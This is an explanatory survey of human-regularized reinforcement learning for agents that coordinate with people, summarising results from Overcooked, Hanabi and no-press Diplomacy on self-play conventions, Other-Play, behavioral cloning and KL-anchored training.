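# Human-regularized reinforcement learning for coordinating with human partners

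## The games, the partners and the basic methods

Human-regularized reinforcement learning trains artificial agents to work alongside people. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward whatever raised the reward. An agent trained only on this reward can settle on behavior that no person would recognize. Human regularization also penalizes the agent for acting unlike the people in a collection of recorded games. Most of the evidence that this helps agents coordinate with people comes from the cooking game Overcooked, the card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy.

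In the basic problem, an agent and a person who have never met share a reward. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with ten identical levers. You and a stranger each choose one without talking, and you both get 1 point if your choices match. Guessing earns 0.1 points on average. Two friends who had agreed on the fourth lever beforehand would score every time, as would two who had agreed on the seventh, but a pair made up of one person from each group would score nothing. "Always the fourth" is a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to coordinate that succeeds only if all partners follow it. If one of the ten levers is changed to give 0.9 points instead of 1, guessing among the other nine earns about 0.11 on average, so two sensible strangers should both choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out.

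Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a new partner without practice or prior agreement. In the original, narrower sense, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) restates it, designers may agree on a learning rule but get no data on how their future partners behave. A method that learns from recorded human games uses such data, so it fits only the broader sense, which covers playing with a person the method has never played with before.

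### Policies and partners

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Pull the fourth lever" and "pull each lever with probability 0.1" are both policies. The *return* is the total reward over a game, so a kitchen team that serves six soups at 20 points each has a return of 120. Training algorithms often count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, but the game scores in this literature are plain totals. A player has only a *partial observation* when they can't see something that matters, such as their own cards in Hanabi. A good policy then has to use the history of what the player has seen so far.

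$J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the average return when one player follows policy $\pi_1$ and the other follows $\pi_2$. In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself, so training looks for a policy with a high $J(\pi, \pi)$. With ten equal levers, training can settle on any lever and get a perfect score. For example, a run that happens to drift toward the fourth lever ends there.

*Cross-play* pairs agents that did not train together, $J(\pi_A, \pi_B)$, to test whether their conventions match. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) has the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each self-play run settles at random on left or right, and robots from separate runs then crash half the time. Cross-play needs no human volunteers, which makes it a cheap first check. If two runs of one training method cannot work together, Hu and colleagues reason,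 neither is likely to work with a person. (The inference goes only one way: two agents can agree with each other on something people don't do.)

A *best response* is the policy with the highest return against a given, fixed partner. Suppose the stranger at the levers pulls the fourth one 70% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The best response is to pull the fourth every time, for an average of 0.7 points. Copying the stranger's habits exactly would earn only about 0.5, because both players would then sometimes pull other levers, and rarely the same one. A good partner for a person therefore need not imitate that person.

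Computing a best response requires a model of the partner. For human partners, the usual model comes from *behavioral cloning*, which is supervised learning that predicts a person's next action from recorded play. The training data pair each situation with the action a person took in it, and training raises the probability that the model gives to the recorded actions. If people next to an onion dispenser pick up an onion in eight out of ten recorded cases, the model should give that action a probability of about 0.8. The resulting policy is called the *clone*. Training uses no reward, so the clone learns people's mistakes along with their skills.

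### Measuring the distance between two policies

Penalizing an agent for departing from human play requires a number for how far it has departed. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an agent's policy $\pi$ and a human-like policy $\tau$ in a given situation it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)},$$

where the sum runs over the available actions. Identical policies have a divergence of zero, and all others a positive one.

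If people in a corridor step left 90% of the time and right 10%, an agent that does each half the time has a divergence, using natural logarithms, of $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1)$, or $-0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$. An agent that always steps left has a divergence of only 0.11, although it is more rigid than people are, while one that always steps right has a divergence of 2.30. The divergence is therefore large when an agent often does what people rarely do, but small when it does the usual thing too reliably.

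The KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two policies in the corridor example gives $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, which is 0.37 rather than 0.51. The difference can be much larger. If people never step right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau)$ is infinite for any agent that sometimes does, while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \parallel \pi)$ is only 0.69 for an agent that steps right half the time. The order of the arguments is therefore part of the method, and it can vary within a single paper. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a tree search for chess and Go that implicitly relies on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \parallel \pi)$, and an algorithm for Diplomacy that uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau)$.

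### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked for research. Two cooks move around a small grid of floor tiles, counters, pots and dispensers. At every timestep, each cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with the tile it faces, for example to pick up an onion or put one down. Three onions go into a pot and cook for 20 timesteps. A cook then fetches a dish, fills it with soup and carries it to the serving area, and both players receive 20 points. Carroll and colleagues score each team over 400 timesteps, and a difference of 20 points between two teams equals one soup.

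Five kitchens have become standard. The last column below gives the average score that *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports for self-play, where agents are paired with the partner they trained with. These scores give a rough idea of what a well-practiced team can achieve.

| Layout | What it tests | Self-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving in a tight shared space without colliding | 259 |
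| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work so that each cook does what its side of the kitchen makes easy | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | Getting around a loop between opposite corners without blocking each other | 214 |
| Forced Coordination | Working out a joint plan when neither cook can serve a soup alone | 199 |
| Counter Circuit | Finding a shortcut: passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it | 163 |

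In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, the two starting positions require different work. An agent can do well in one and badly in the other, so Carroll and colleagues report results for both positions.

In Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has private information that the other needs. The difficulty is in dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. Gessler and colleagues consider the lack of private information a serious flaw in a test of coordination with strangers, and their version of the game adds hidden recipes. The original kitchens are still in use. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) uses the same five layouts and 20-point reward, and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lists Overcooked among the field's most widely used benchmarks.

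### Two-player Hanabi

In Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees the partner's hand but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in each color. The players work together to try to build one stack per color, from 1 up to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names a color or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand, which uses one of the team's eight tokens. Discarding a card returns a token, as does completing a stack. A player can play a card without knowing what it is. The team earns a point if the card fits next on its stack and otherwise loses one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or after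 each player has taken one more turn once the deck runs out.

A perfect game is worth 25 points. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players the color and rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. A partner who uses a hint token to point at one red card probably wants you to play it, even if you don't know its rank. Human players have developed systems of such conventions, and two strangers may well use different ones.

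Published scores depend heavily on how a paper treats a team that loses its third life. Under the official rules the team scores zero, however many cards it has placed. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) follows this rule in its tests with people, as does the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). Much of the research before 2019 let the team keep its points, as did the tests with people in the 2020 lever-game paper. A team that places 18 cards before its third mistake scores 0 under the official rules and 18 under the other method, so averages from the two kinds of paper are not comparable.

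Hu, Wu and colleagues trained on roughly 235,000 online two-player games with an average score of 15.88. They report that raising a policy's score from 20 to 21 points takes about as much training as reaching 20 from scratch.

### No-press Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on a map of 75 provinces. Of these provinces, 34 contain supply centers, and a player who controls 18 centers wins outright. Each player starts with three or four centers and the same number of units.

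All players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can stay in place, move to a neighboring province, carry another unit across water, or support a neighboring unit, including one that belongs to another player. Support makes cooperation possible and almost essential for winning. In the ordinary game, players negotiate before each turn. The "no-press" version forbids talking, so players can make or accept offers only through their moves.

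A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so even a player with only three units has more than 17,000 possible combinations of orders. The six other players choose their orders at the same time.

Many games end in a draw. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) score these draws in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* by squaring each player's number of centers and dividing by the sum of everyone's squares. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centers, they score about 66%, 23% and 11%. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so the average score is one seventh, or about 14.3%.

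Diplomacy differs from the other two games because its players don't share a reward, and whatever one player gains, the rest lose between them. But a player whom nobody will support will struggle, so an agent still has to predict what people will do and act in ways they understand.

### Human data as partner and as anchor

Recorded games can be used in two ways when training an agent. One is to build its partner. Carroll and colleagues train a clone on these games, freeze it, and use it as the second cook in the kitchen. The clone is then part of the agent's environment, like a pot that takes 20 timesteps to cook, and ordinary reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response to it. The agent itself can learn any behavior that raises the score with this partner.

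The human-imitating policy can also be used in the agent's own objective, as an *anchor policy*. Training then subtracts from the agent's reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the anchor policy. The weight of this penalty, λ, is the *anchor strength*. When λ is zero the agent optimizes only its reward, and when λ is very large it plays more or less like the anchor policy.

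The difference matters in Hanabi when an agent discovers that a seemingly pointless hint about blue cards makes the clone play the right card. If the clone is only a training partner, the agent keeps giving the hint because it earns points, although it would baffle a real person. If the clone is also the anchor, the agent is penalized each time it gives the hint, because people hardly ever do so in that position.

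In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues use two values of λ, one for the players the agent expects to meet and one for the agent itself. If both are very high, everybody plays like the clone. If both are near zero, the human data have almost no effect and the players move toward an equilibrium of the bare game, in which no player gains by changing only their own policy. If λ is high for the others and zero for the agent, the agent learns a best response to the clone. Their own agents expect a mixture of more and less human-like players, and play with a low but nonzero λ themselves. In Hanabi, Hu, Wu and colleagues also use human data for both the partner and the anchor. The agent trains with a strengthened version of the clone and is anchored to the original.

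## Why agents trained with themselves fail with people

Self-play has produced superhuman agents for chess, Go and poker without any data on how people play. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why the same approach can fail in teamwork. In both trees the agent moves left or right, then the person does, and the agent plans as if the person never makes a mistake.

An agent plays two games with a person, assuming in both that the person will play perfectly. The first game is zero-sum, so whatever the agent wins, the person loses. The agent goes right, where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the second game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because a perfect partner would then choose the branch worth 8, but the person chooses the wrong branch and both get 1, the lowest payoff in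 the game. The agent misjudged the person equally badly in both games, but it scored lower than it expected only in the game with a shared payoff.

Coordination can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) explains why. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy gives the best possible guarantee against every opponent, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. In a coordination game it does matter, because two equilibria can be incompatible, meaning that if each player follows a different one, the result is not an equilibrium. In one of the paper's simulations, ten agents crossing a small grid learned to keep to one side of the road, but agents from separate training runs learned different sides. Agents did well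 with partners from their own run and worse with partners that had learned the other side.

Self-play also gives cooperating agents little reason to look for other solutions. In a zero-sum game, each player earns rewards by exploiting the other's weaknesses, so both keep meeting new styles of play. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that in a cooperative game, once two partners have found something that works, neither gains by trying something else alone, so they stop exploring.

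Teams that mix people with agents trained by methods like self-play have nonetheless done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the agents were very good individual players, which would improve a team's results even if its members coordinated poorly.

### The lever game and Other-Play

Hu and colleagues trained self-play agents on the version of the lever game in which nine levers give 1 point and one gives 0.9. The agents scored the full 1 point with their own training partners, but their expected score with agents from other runs was only about 0.11. They would have done far better with those agents if they had all chosen the 0.9 lever, but a successful self-play run never picks it, because an agent playing with a copy of itself scores 0.1 points less with that lever than with any other.

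Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, uses the game's *symmetries*. A symmetry is a relabeling of situations and actions that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. Swapping two of the 1-point levers gives the same game, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever does not. If Φ is the set of all such relabelings, Other-Play looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi, \phi(\pi)),$$

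the average return with a partner who follows the same policy under a random relabeling φ. Self-play corresponds to leaving out φ.

Suppose an agent always pulls the fourth lever, one of the nine. Its relabeled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the agent earns 1/9 on average. If the agent always pulls the 0.9 lever instead, its partner does too, because no symmetry moves that lever, and the agent earns 0.9. Mixing the two doesn't help, because an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *p*, and one of the others the rest of the time, earns $0.9p^2 + (1-p)^2/9$ on average, which is highest at *p* = 1. In the experiment, Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever and kept earning 0.9 with partners from other runs.

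In Hanabi the five colors are interchangeable. Other-Play therefore shuffles them separately for each agent in every training game, so that one agent's blue may be the other's red, and a private meaning for "blue" alone can no longer pay off. Hu and colleagues tried this on the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement learning method for the game. They trained twelve agents of each type and paired them with each other:

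| Training method | With own training partner | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + card prediction + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The problem does not show in the first column. "Card prediction" is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or unknown. On its own, it helped slightly more than Other-Play did, perhaps because it pushes agents to act on what they can infer about their cards.

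Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with each of two agents. The teams averaged 9.15 points with a self-play agent and 15.75 with an Other-Play agent that had also trained on card prediction. They lost all three lives in 85% of games with the self-play agent and 45% with the Other-Play agent, though they kept their points under the scoring in this test. The same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its score with near-identical agents was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

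Other-Play is limited because the designer must supply the symmetries and because some private codes still work after the labels are shuffled. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works just as well however the colors are labeled. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* proves a related result for a two-stage lever game. The game's optimal policies fall into several classes, and relabeling can't turn a policy from one class into a policy from another. An Other-Play algorithm that doesn't always settle on the same class is suboptimal there, because separately trained agents can end up in different classes. When no option stands out, as with ten equal levers, Other-Play can only choose at random. Symmetry also doesn't reveal which arbitrary convention people already follow, such as which side of the road they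 drive on.

### Private codes in Hanabi

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a self-play agent that averaged 24.17 out of 25 points in two-player Hanabi. When one copy of the agent hinted "red" or "yellow", the other responded by playing its newest card in over 80% of cases. After "white" or "blue", it discarded its newest card in over 25% of cases. The code is efficient because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn, and a single hint gets it played. All the best agents in the study reserved two colors for this message. Foerster, Song and colleagues estimate that about 40% of what the agents knew about their hands came from conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards.

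A person who hears "red" from such an agent learns which cards are red but has no reason to act on the newest one. Another self-play agent may do no better. In one of the worst pairings Hu and colleagues tested, an agent hinted a particular color to get its partner to discard the first card, but the partner played the second.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, give a reason to doubt that an agent meant for people should avoid conventions altogether. For every card played, they calculate the exact probability that the play would lose a life, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. They then subtract how often such plays actually lost a life. The difference is large when players read more into hints than their literal content, or when partners tend to hint at playable cards, which is itself a simple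 convention.

In 425 human games from an online platform, the difference was 26.2 percentage points. Fukushima and Puphal compared this with agents trained by off-belief learning, in which agents at the first level learn to take past actions literally and agents at later levels infer progressively more from them. The difference was 1.6 points at the first level and 21.7 at the fifth, so these people relied on conventions more than any of the agents did.

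Most of the human lead came from hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. Hinting "red" to get the newest card played can be one of these indirect hints. Experienced people are comfortable with indirect hints, but they have learned different conventions for them. The players in this sample belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so the numbers are weak evidence about casual players. With partners like those in the sample, an agent that takes every hint literally would miss much of what they mean.

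### Fixed routines in Overcooked

The self-play agents in Carroll and colleagues' kitchens behaved rigidly. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, an agent usually acted as if both players would move in one direction, clockwise or counterclockwise, for a given part of the job. People had no such preference, so the two would keep colliding until the person gave way.

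In Cramped Room, an agent carrying soup to the serving area always went right and then down, even when a person standing in the top right corner blocked it. Going down and then right would have worked as well. People learned to keep out of the way, which may be why self-play agents did somewhat less badly with real people than with a clone that cannot adapt. Carroll and colleagues offer these observations as speculation and give no counts.

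*PopGen* (2026) reports counts of what a self-play agent does when paired with four partners that each do only part of the job. With a partner that loads and starts the pots but never serves, the agent served about 5.6 soups per game. With either of the two partners that plate and serve but never fetch an onion, it served no soups and put no onions in a pot, while a better-trained agent loaded about five onions per game. With a partner that only fills pots, the self-play agent fetched more than 22 dishes per game but never started a pot, so it had no soup to put in them.

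### Incompatible conventions and unfamiliar states

An agent may stand idle beside an empty pot because it learned a division of labor in which its partner brings the onions, and its current partner is following a different plan. Or it may never have trained in a kitchen where nobody was carrying onions, so its behavior there is more or less accidental. In the first case the agent has to learn its partner's convention, while in the second it needs more varied training but no information about people.

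Gessler and colleagues built a toy problem, the Button Game, in which conventions cannot explain a failure to coordinate. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of *N* buttons. Each button controls two of the 2*N* light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice's choice of button doesn't matter, because Bob only has to check whether the bulb's number is odd or even.

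Ten pairs trained in self-play failed when Gessler and colleagues matched agents with partners from other pairs. If one Alice always presses button 3, her Bob only ever sees bulbs 6 and 7 light up. When a new Alice presses button 5, bulb 10 or 11 lights up, and he has learned nothing about either. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner. In the lever game, by contrast, an agent could not learn which lever a stranger is about to pull, however much experience it had with the levers.

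To find out which problem dominates in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues changed the situations that agents see in training without changing their training partners. They trained ten agents per kitchen. Periodically, they had the agents play in all possible pairings and saved every tenth state of those games. Each agent then returned to ordinary self-play but started its games from randomly chosen saved states. For example, it might start where two other agents had left soup on a counter and both cooks on the wrong side of the room. Because no agent ever trained with a different agent, the ten could not develop a common convention by practicing together. If cross-play improved anyway, unfamiliar states must have been a large part of the problem.

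It did improve. In the table, the gap is the difference between the score with an agent's own training partner and the cross-play score.

| Layout | Standard cross-play (gap) | Cross-play with added states (gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 (2) | 255 (4) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 (0) | 276 (1) |
| Coordination Ring | 96 (118) | 198 (71) |
| Forced Coordination | 138 (61) | 193 (8) |
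| Counter Circuit | 59 (104) | 140 (44) |

Two kitchens had no real gap even without the added states. In Forced Coordination, adding states removed nearly all of the gap, and in the other two kitchens cross-play scores more than doubled and no pairing failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states explains most of the trouble in Overcooked. This is a little overstated for Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points, or three and a half soups, remained. Part of that gap arose because some agents discovered much better routines from the new starting points, raising the average score with their own partners from 214 to 269. This widens the gap even if no agent plays worse with strangers.

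The two causes are also hard to fully separate in these kitchens. Going clockwise around a ring is surely a convention, but both cooks can see the whole room, so an agent that has practiced from enough positions can notice which way its partner is heading and go the same way. Practicing in a wide range of states therefore also makes the agent less dependent on some conventions. It cannot do this when the players must choose at the same moment, or when one knows something the other can't see.

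### What follows for the original kitchens

In one type of OvercookedV2 layout, only one cook can see which recipe the team has to make, and the other has to prepare it. An agent can press a button that reveals the recipe, for a small penalty, or the two can invent a signal, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the counter. Self-play agents invent signals. In the simpler version of the layout, they scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with others, which is worse than the zero they would have scored by doing nothing. Scores can be negative because a team can lose points by serving the wrong dish. Adding states, which had helped so much in the old layouts, only raised the cross-play score to −17, and it made no difference in a larger version.

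It worked better in one layout where an agent can learn the recipe by watching which ingredients its partner puts in the pot. The cross-play score there rose from 36 to 112, compared with about 170 with the usual partner. Other-Play, which shuffled the ingredients during training, improved cross-play in most of the new layouts but always left much of the gap between cross-play and play with the usual partner.

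On this evidence, Gessler and colleagues call the original Overcooked unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination and question methods tested only there. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) similarly criticizes the five standard kitchens because they contain only onions and allow a single recipe, so an agent has to work out where its partner is going but never what the partner is cooking.

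All of these comparisons pair agents with agents, so they don't show how well agents play with people. Asymmetric Advantages has no cross-play gap, yet Carroll and colleagues saw agents there waiting at the top pot while people used the bottom one. Agents that share a habit can coordinate well with each other even when the habit doesn't suit a human partner. Gessler and colleagues also tried playing with Carroll and colleagues' published agents in Cramped Room, the easiest kitchen. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. A kitchen can therefore be a poor test of conventions and still be one where agents struggle to work with a person.

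Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, look for such failures with small hand-written tests. Some place the agent in an odd situation where the right move is the same whoever the partner is, such as when a finished soup has been left on a counter. Others check how the agent responds to a particular partner, such as one who has walked away from the keyboard. None of the agents they trained scored above 65%, even though they had trained with models of human players. A hand-designed planner scored 86% on the odd situations and 95% on the partner tests that don't require memory. Training from more varied states raised the agents' test scores but lowered their average reward in ordinary validation games, so anyone judging by average reward alone would have rejected the more robust agent.

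These findings matter for human data because a clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it also meets more unfamiliar states. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues considered whether their own agent had improved only because its partner was erratic, rather than because the partner resembled a person. They thought this unlikely because agents trained with a population of partners should also have met more varied states but still did badly, as did planning algorithms, which can handle any state by design. They conceded that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance, and proposed testing this by training a single self-play agent on arbitrary kitchens.

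Jha and colleagues later ran something close to that test. They began with a small grid game in which two agents must go to different goal squares. Ordinary self-play agents settle on a rule like "red goes up, blue goes down" and fail with a partner who learned the opposite. When Jha and colleagues randomized the starting and goal squares in every game, self-play agents reached a normalized score of 0.931 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.955 for a hypothetical agent that always responds perfectly. They then trained agents on randomly generated Overcooked kitchens, and these agents worked better with people than did agents trained with varied partners in one kitchen.

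So training in varied surroundings can provide part of the benefit that Carroll and colleagues attributed to human data, but it doesn't always prevent conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a foraging game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Self-play agents trained on many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners and positions. Zhang and colleagues also examined self-play agents trained across many Overcooked kitchens. In Counter Circuit, when holding an onion directly below a pot, some of these agents tended to turn to the pot and others tended to walk on to the left.

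## Cloning human players and training an agent to partner the clone

Training in many kitchens prepares an agent for unusual situations, but finding out which of several workable habits people already have takes other evidence, such as recordings of people playing. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues used such recordings in about the most direct way to make a teammate. They cloned the human players and trained a best response to the clone. They call the resulting agent PPO_BC, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call the method "behavioral cloning play".

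Carroll and colleagues deliberately used a crude human model, reasoning that if it helped, more sophisticated ones would too. Agents trained without any human data have since outscored their 2019 agent.

### Recording people and cloning them

Pairs of people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, played in the five standard kitchens. Each game ran for about 1,200 timesteps, three times as long as the later test games. Carroll and colleagues threw out games that had ended early and games with very low scores. They set the cutoff at roughly what one person could earn cooking alone. (In Forced Coordination a lone cook can't serve anything, so the cutoff there must have had some other basis.)

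| Layout | Games kept | Score cutoff | How well most clones played with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 16 | 220 | About like an average person |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 17 | 280 | About like an average person |
| Coordination Ring | 16 | 150 | About like an average person |
| Forced Coordination | 12 | 160 | Much worse |
| Counter Circuit | 15 | 180 | Much worse |

This left about 18,000 timesteps per kitchen. Both players act at every timestep, so each kitchen's recordings contain about 36,000 examples of a person's action in a given situation. Carroll and colleagues randomly split each kitchen's games into two groups and trained the clone on one and a second model, the human proxy, on the other. The agent trains with the clone and is paired with the proxy only in the test, where the proxy stands in for a person.

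After the split, and with 15% of the data set aside to check the fit, each model had about 15,000 training examples. That is very little, since the Hanabi researchers mentioned earlier had some 235,000 whole games. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) is a later attempt at human models that need less data.

To make the most of so few examples, Carroll and colleagues designed the clone's input by hand, as 64 numbers. Most give the position, relative to the player, of the other cook, the serving area, the two kinds of dispenser, and the nearest onion, dish and soup. Others locate a pot in each of five conditions: empty, holding one onion, holding two, cooking, or ready. The rest give the player's own position, the direction it faces and whether it stands next to an empty counter. Relative positions help because "the onion is two tiles to my left" is encoded the same way anywhere in the room, so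 the clone can learn something about many places from one recorded action.

The 64 numbers pass through two layers of 64 units each, and the network then gives a probability for each of the six actions. A network of this shape has only about 8,700 adjustable weights. For each recorded situation *s* and human action *a*, training tries to reduce the cross-entropy loss

$$-\log \pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s).$$

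The loss is 0.22 if the clone gives the recorded action a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if the probability is only 0.1. Carroll and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish an imitator's play from the recordings and trains the imitator to make its play harder to distinguish. Plain cloning worked better in their preliminary experiments.

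The clone has no memory. If it walks into its partner and neither moves, it faces the same situation at the next timestep and will probably do the same thing. Some clones got stuck this way for long stretches. Carroll and colleagues therefore made a clone take a random action after three timesteps in the same position. As far as they could tell, this had no other important effect, although a clone waiting at a pot for its soup would presumably trigger the rule too.

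They trained five clones and five proxies for each kitchen from different random seeds, then picked one of each by hand. They wanted a proxy that scored slightly higher than the clone, because the proxy stood in for the human players, and a clone usually plays a little worse than the people it imitates.

### Making the clone part of the kitchen

Once the clone is frozen, the two-player game becomes a one-player game. Let $T(s' \mid s, a, a_H)$ be the probability that the kitchen goes from situation *s* to situation *s′* when the agent does *a* and its partner does $a_H$. With the clone as partner, the agent in effect faces

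$$T'(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_{\text{clone}}(a_H \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, a_H).$$

Suppose the clone, standing at the onion dispenser, picks up an onion with probability 0.8. The agent treats this as a chance event. If the pot needs one more onion, the agent can learn that fetching a dish usually yields more reward than fetching another onion. Since $T'$ stays the same throughout training, any single-agent algorithm can search for the policy that yields the most reward under it. The clone never changes in response to the agent, so the two cannot develop private conventions together as self-play partners do.

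Carroll and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It plays a batch of games, here 12,000 timesteps or the equivalent of 30 test games, and estimates for every action how much better things went than the agent would normally expect. This difference is the advantage *A*. PPO then changes the policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big],$$

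where *r* is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε at 0.05, as in these experiments, PPO gives no further credit for raising a good action's probability from 0.20 beyond 0.21 in one round. This keeps a lucky batch of games from overturning the whole policy.

An untrained agent acting at random will hardly ever complete a soup, so it would rarely receive any reward to learn from. Carroll and colleagues added small rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while soup is cooking and filling the dish, then gradually reduced them to zero. The agent also receives more information than the clone, in a stack of 20 grids that together describe the kitchen completely, and it uses a larger network of a kind common in image recognition.

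In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to cook properly, because the clone served soups by itself and both players got the points. Judging by the score cutoffs, a person alone in Cramped Room can make roughly 220 points in 1,200 timesteps, or about 73 in a game of 400, so an agent with a partner that good could earn as much by keeping out of the way. Its first attempts to help would probably lower the score, since a beginner in a small kitchen mostly blocks the path.

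Carroll and colleagues solved this by starting the agent in self-play, where its partner is as unskilled as it is and won't do the cooking for it. In Cramped Room, the agent played only with itself for the first 500,000 timesteps. The share of self-play then fell linearly to zero at 3 million timesteps, with the clone as partner the rest of the time. Three other kitchens had similar schedules, with self-play ending between 4 and 7 million timesteps. Forced Coordination needed no self-play phase because the team earns nothing there unless both cooks work.

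Starting in self-play only partly solved the problem. From one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the finished agent still left most of the hard work to its partner. An agent may also carry habits from self-play into training with the clone, and that training corrects only the habits that lower its score with the clone.

### Scores with the human proxy

In simulation, Carroll and colleagues tested each type of agent with the proxy from both starting positions. They averaged the results over 100 games and repeated the training with five random seeds.

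They compared the best response to the clone with two types of agent trained without human data. One trained in ordinary self-play. The other came from population-based training, in which three agents trained with one another while the algorithm periodically replaced the weakest with a slightly altered copy of the strongest. They also used the clone itself as an agent, to test whether imitation alone was enough.

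Lastly, they trained a "gold standard" agent in the same way as the best response to the clone, but with the proxy as its training partner. Because this agent had practiced with the exact partner it would meet in the test, its score gives a rough ceiling on what the training method could achieve with that partner.

When paired with the proxy, the self-play and population-trained agents usually scored lowest and struggled to match the clone. The best response to the clone outscored them and the clone, and came closer to the gold standard. The gold standard scored less than two self-play agents playing together because the proxy makes mistakes that no partner can fully make up for.

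The gold standard agent had the same poor cook for a partner as the self-play agents did when paired with the proxy, but it scored far more. Most of the drop in self-play agents' scores between playing with each other and playing with the proxy was therefore avoidable, rather than a result of the proxy's poor cooking. The remaining gap between the gold standard and the best response to the clone comes from differences between the clone and the proxy.

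Those differences were probably small compared with those between a clone and a real person. Carroll and colleagues built both models from the same pool of games, with the same input, network and rule for getting unstuck, and they say the clone is in all likelihood closer to the proxy than to a real person. The simulation therefore shows what the method can do with a fairly accurate human model.

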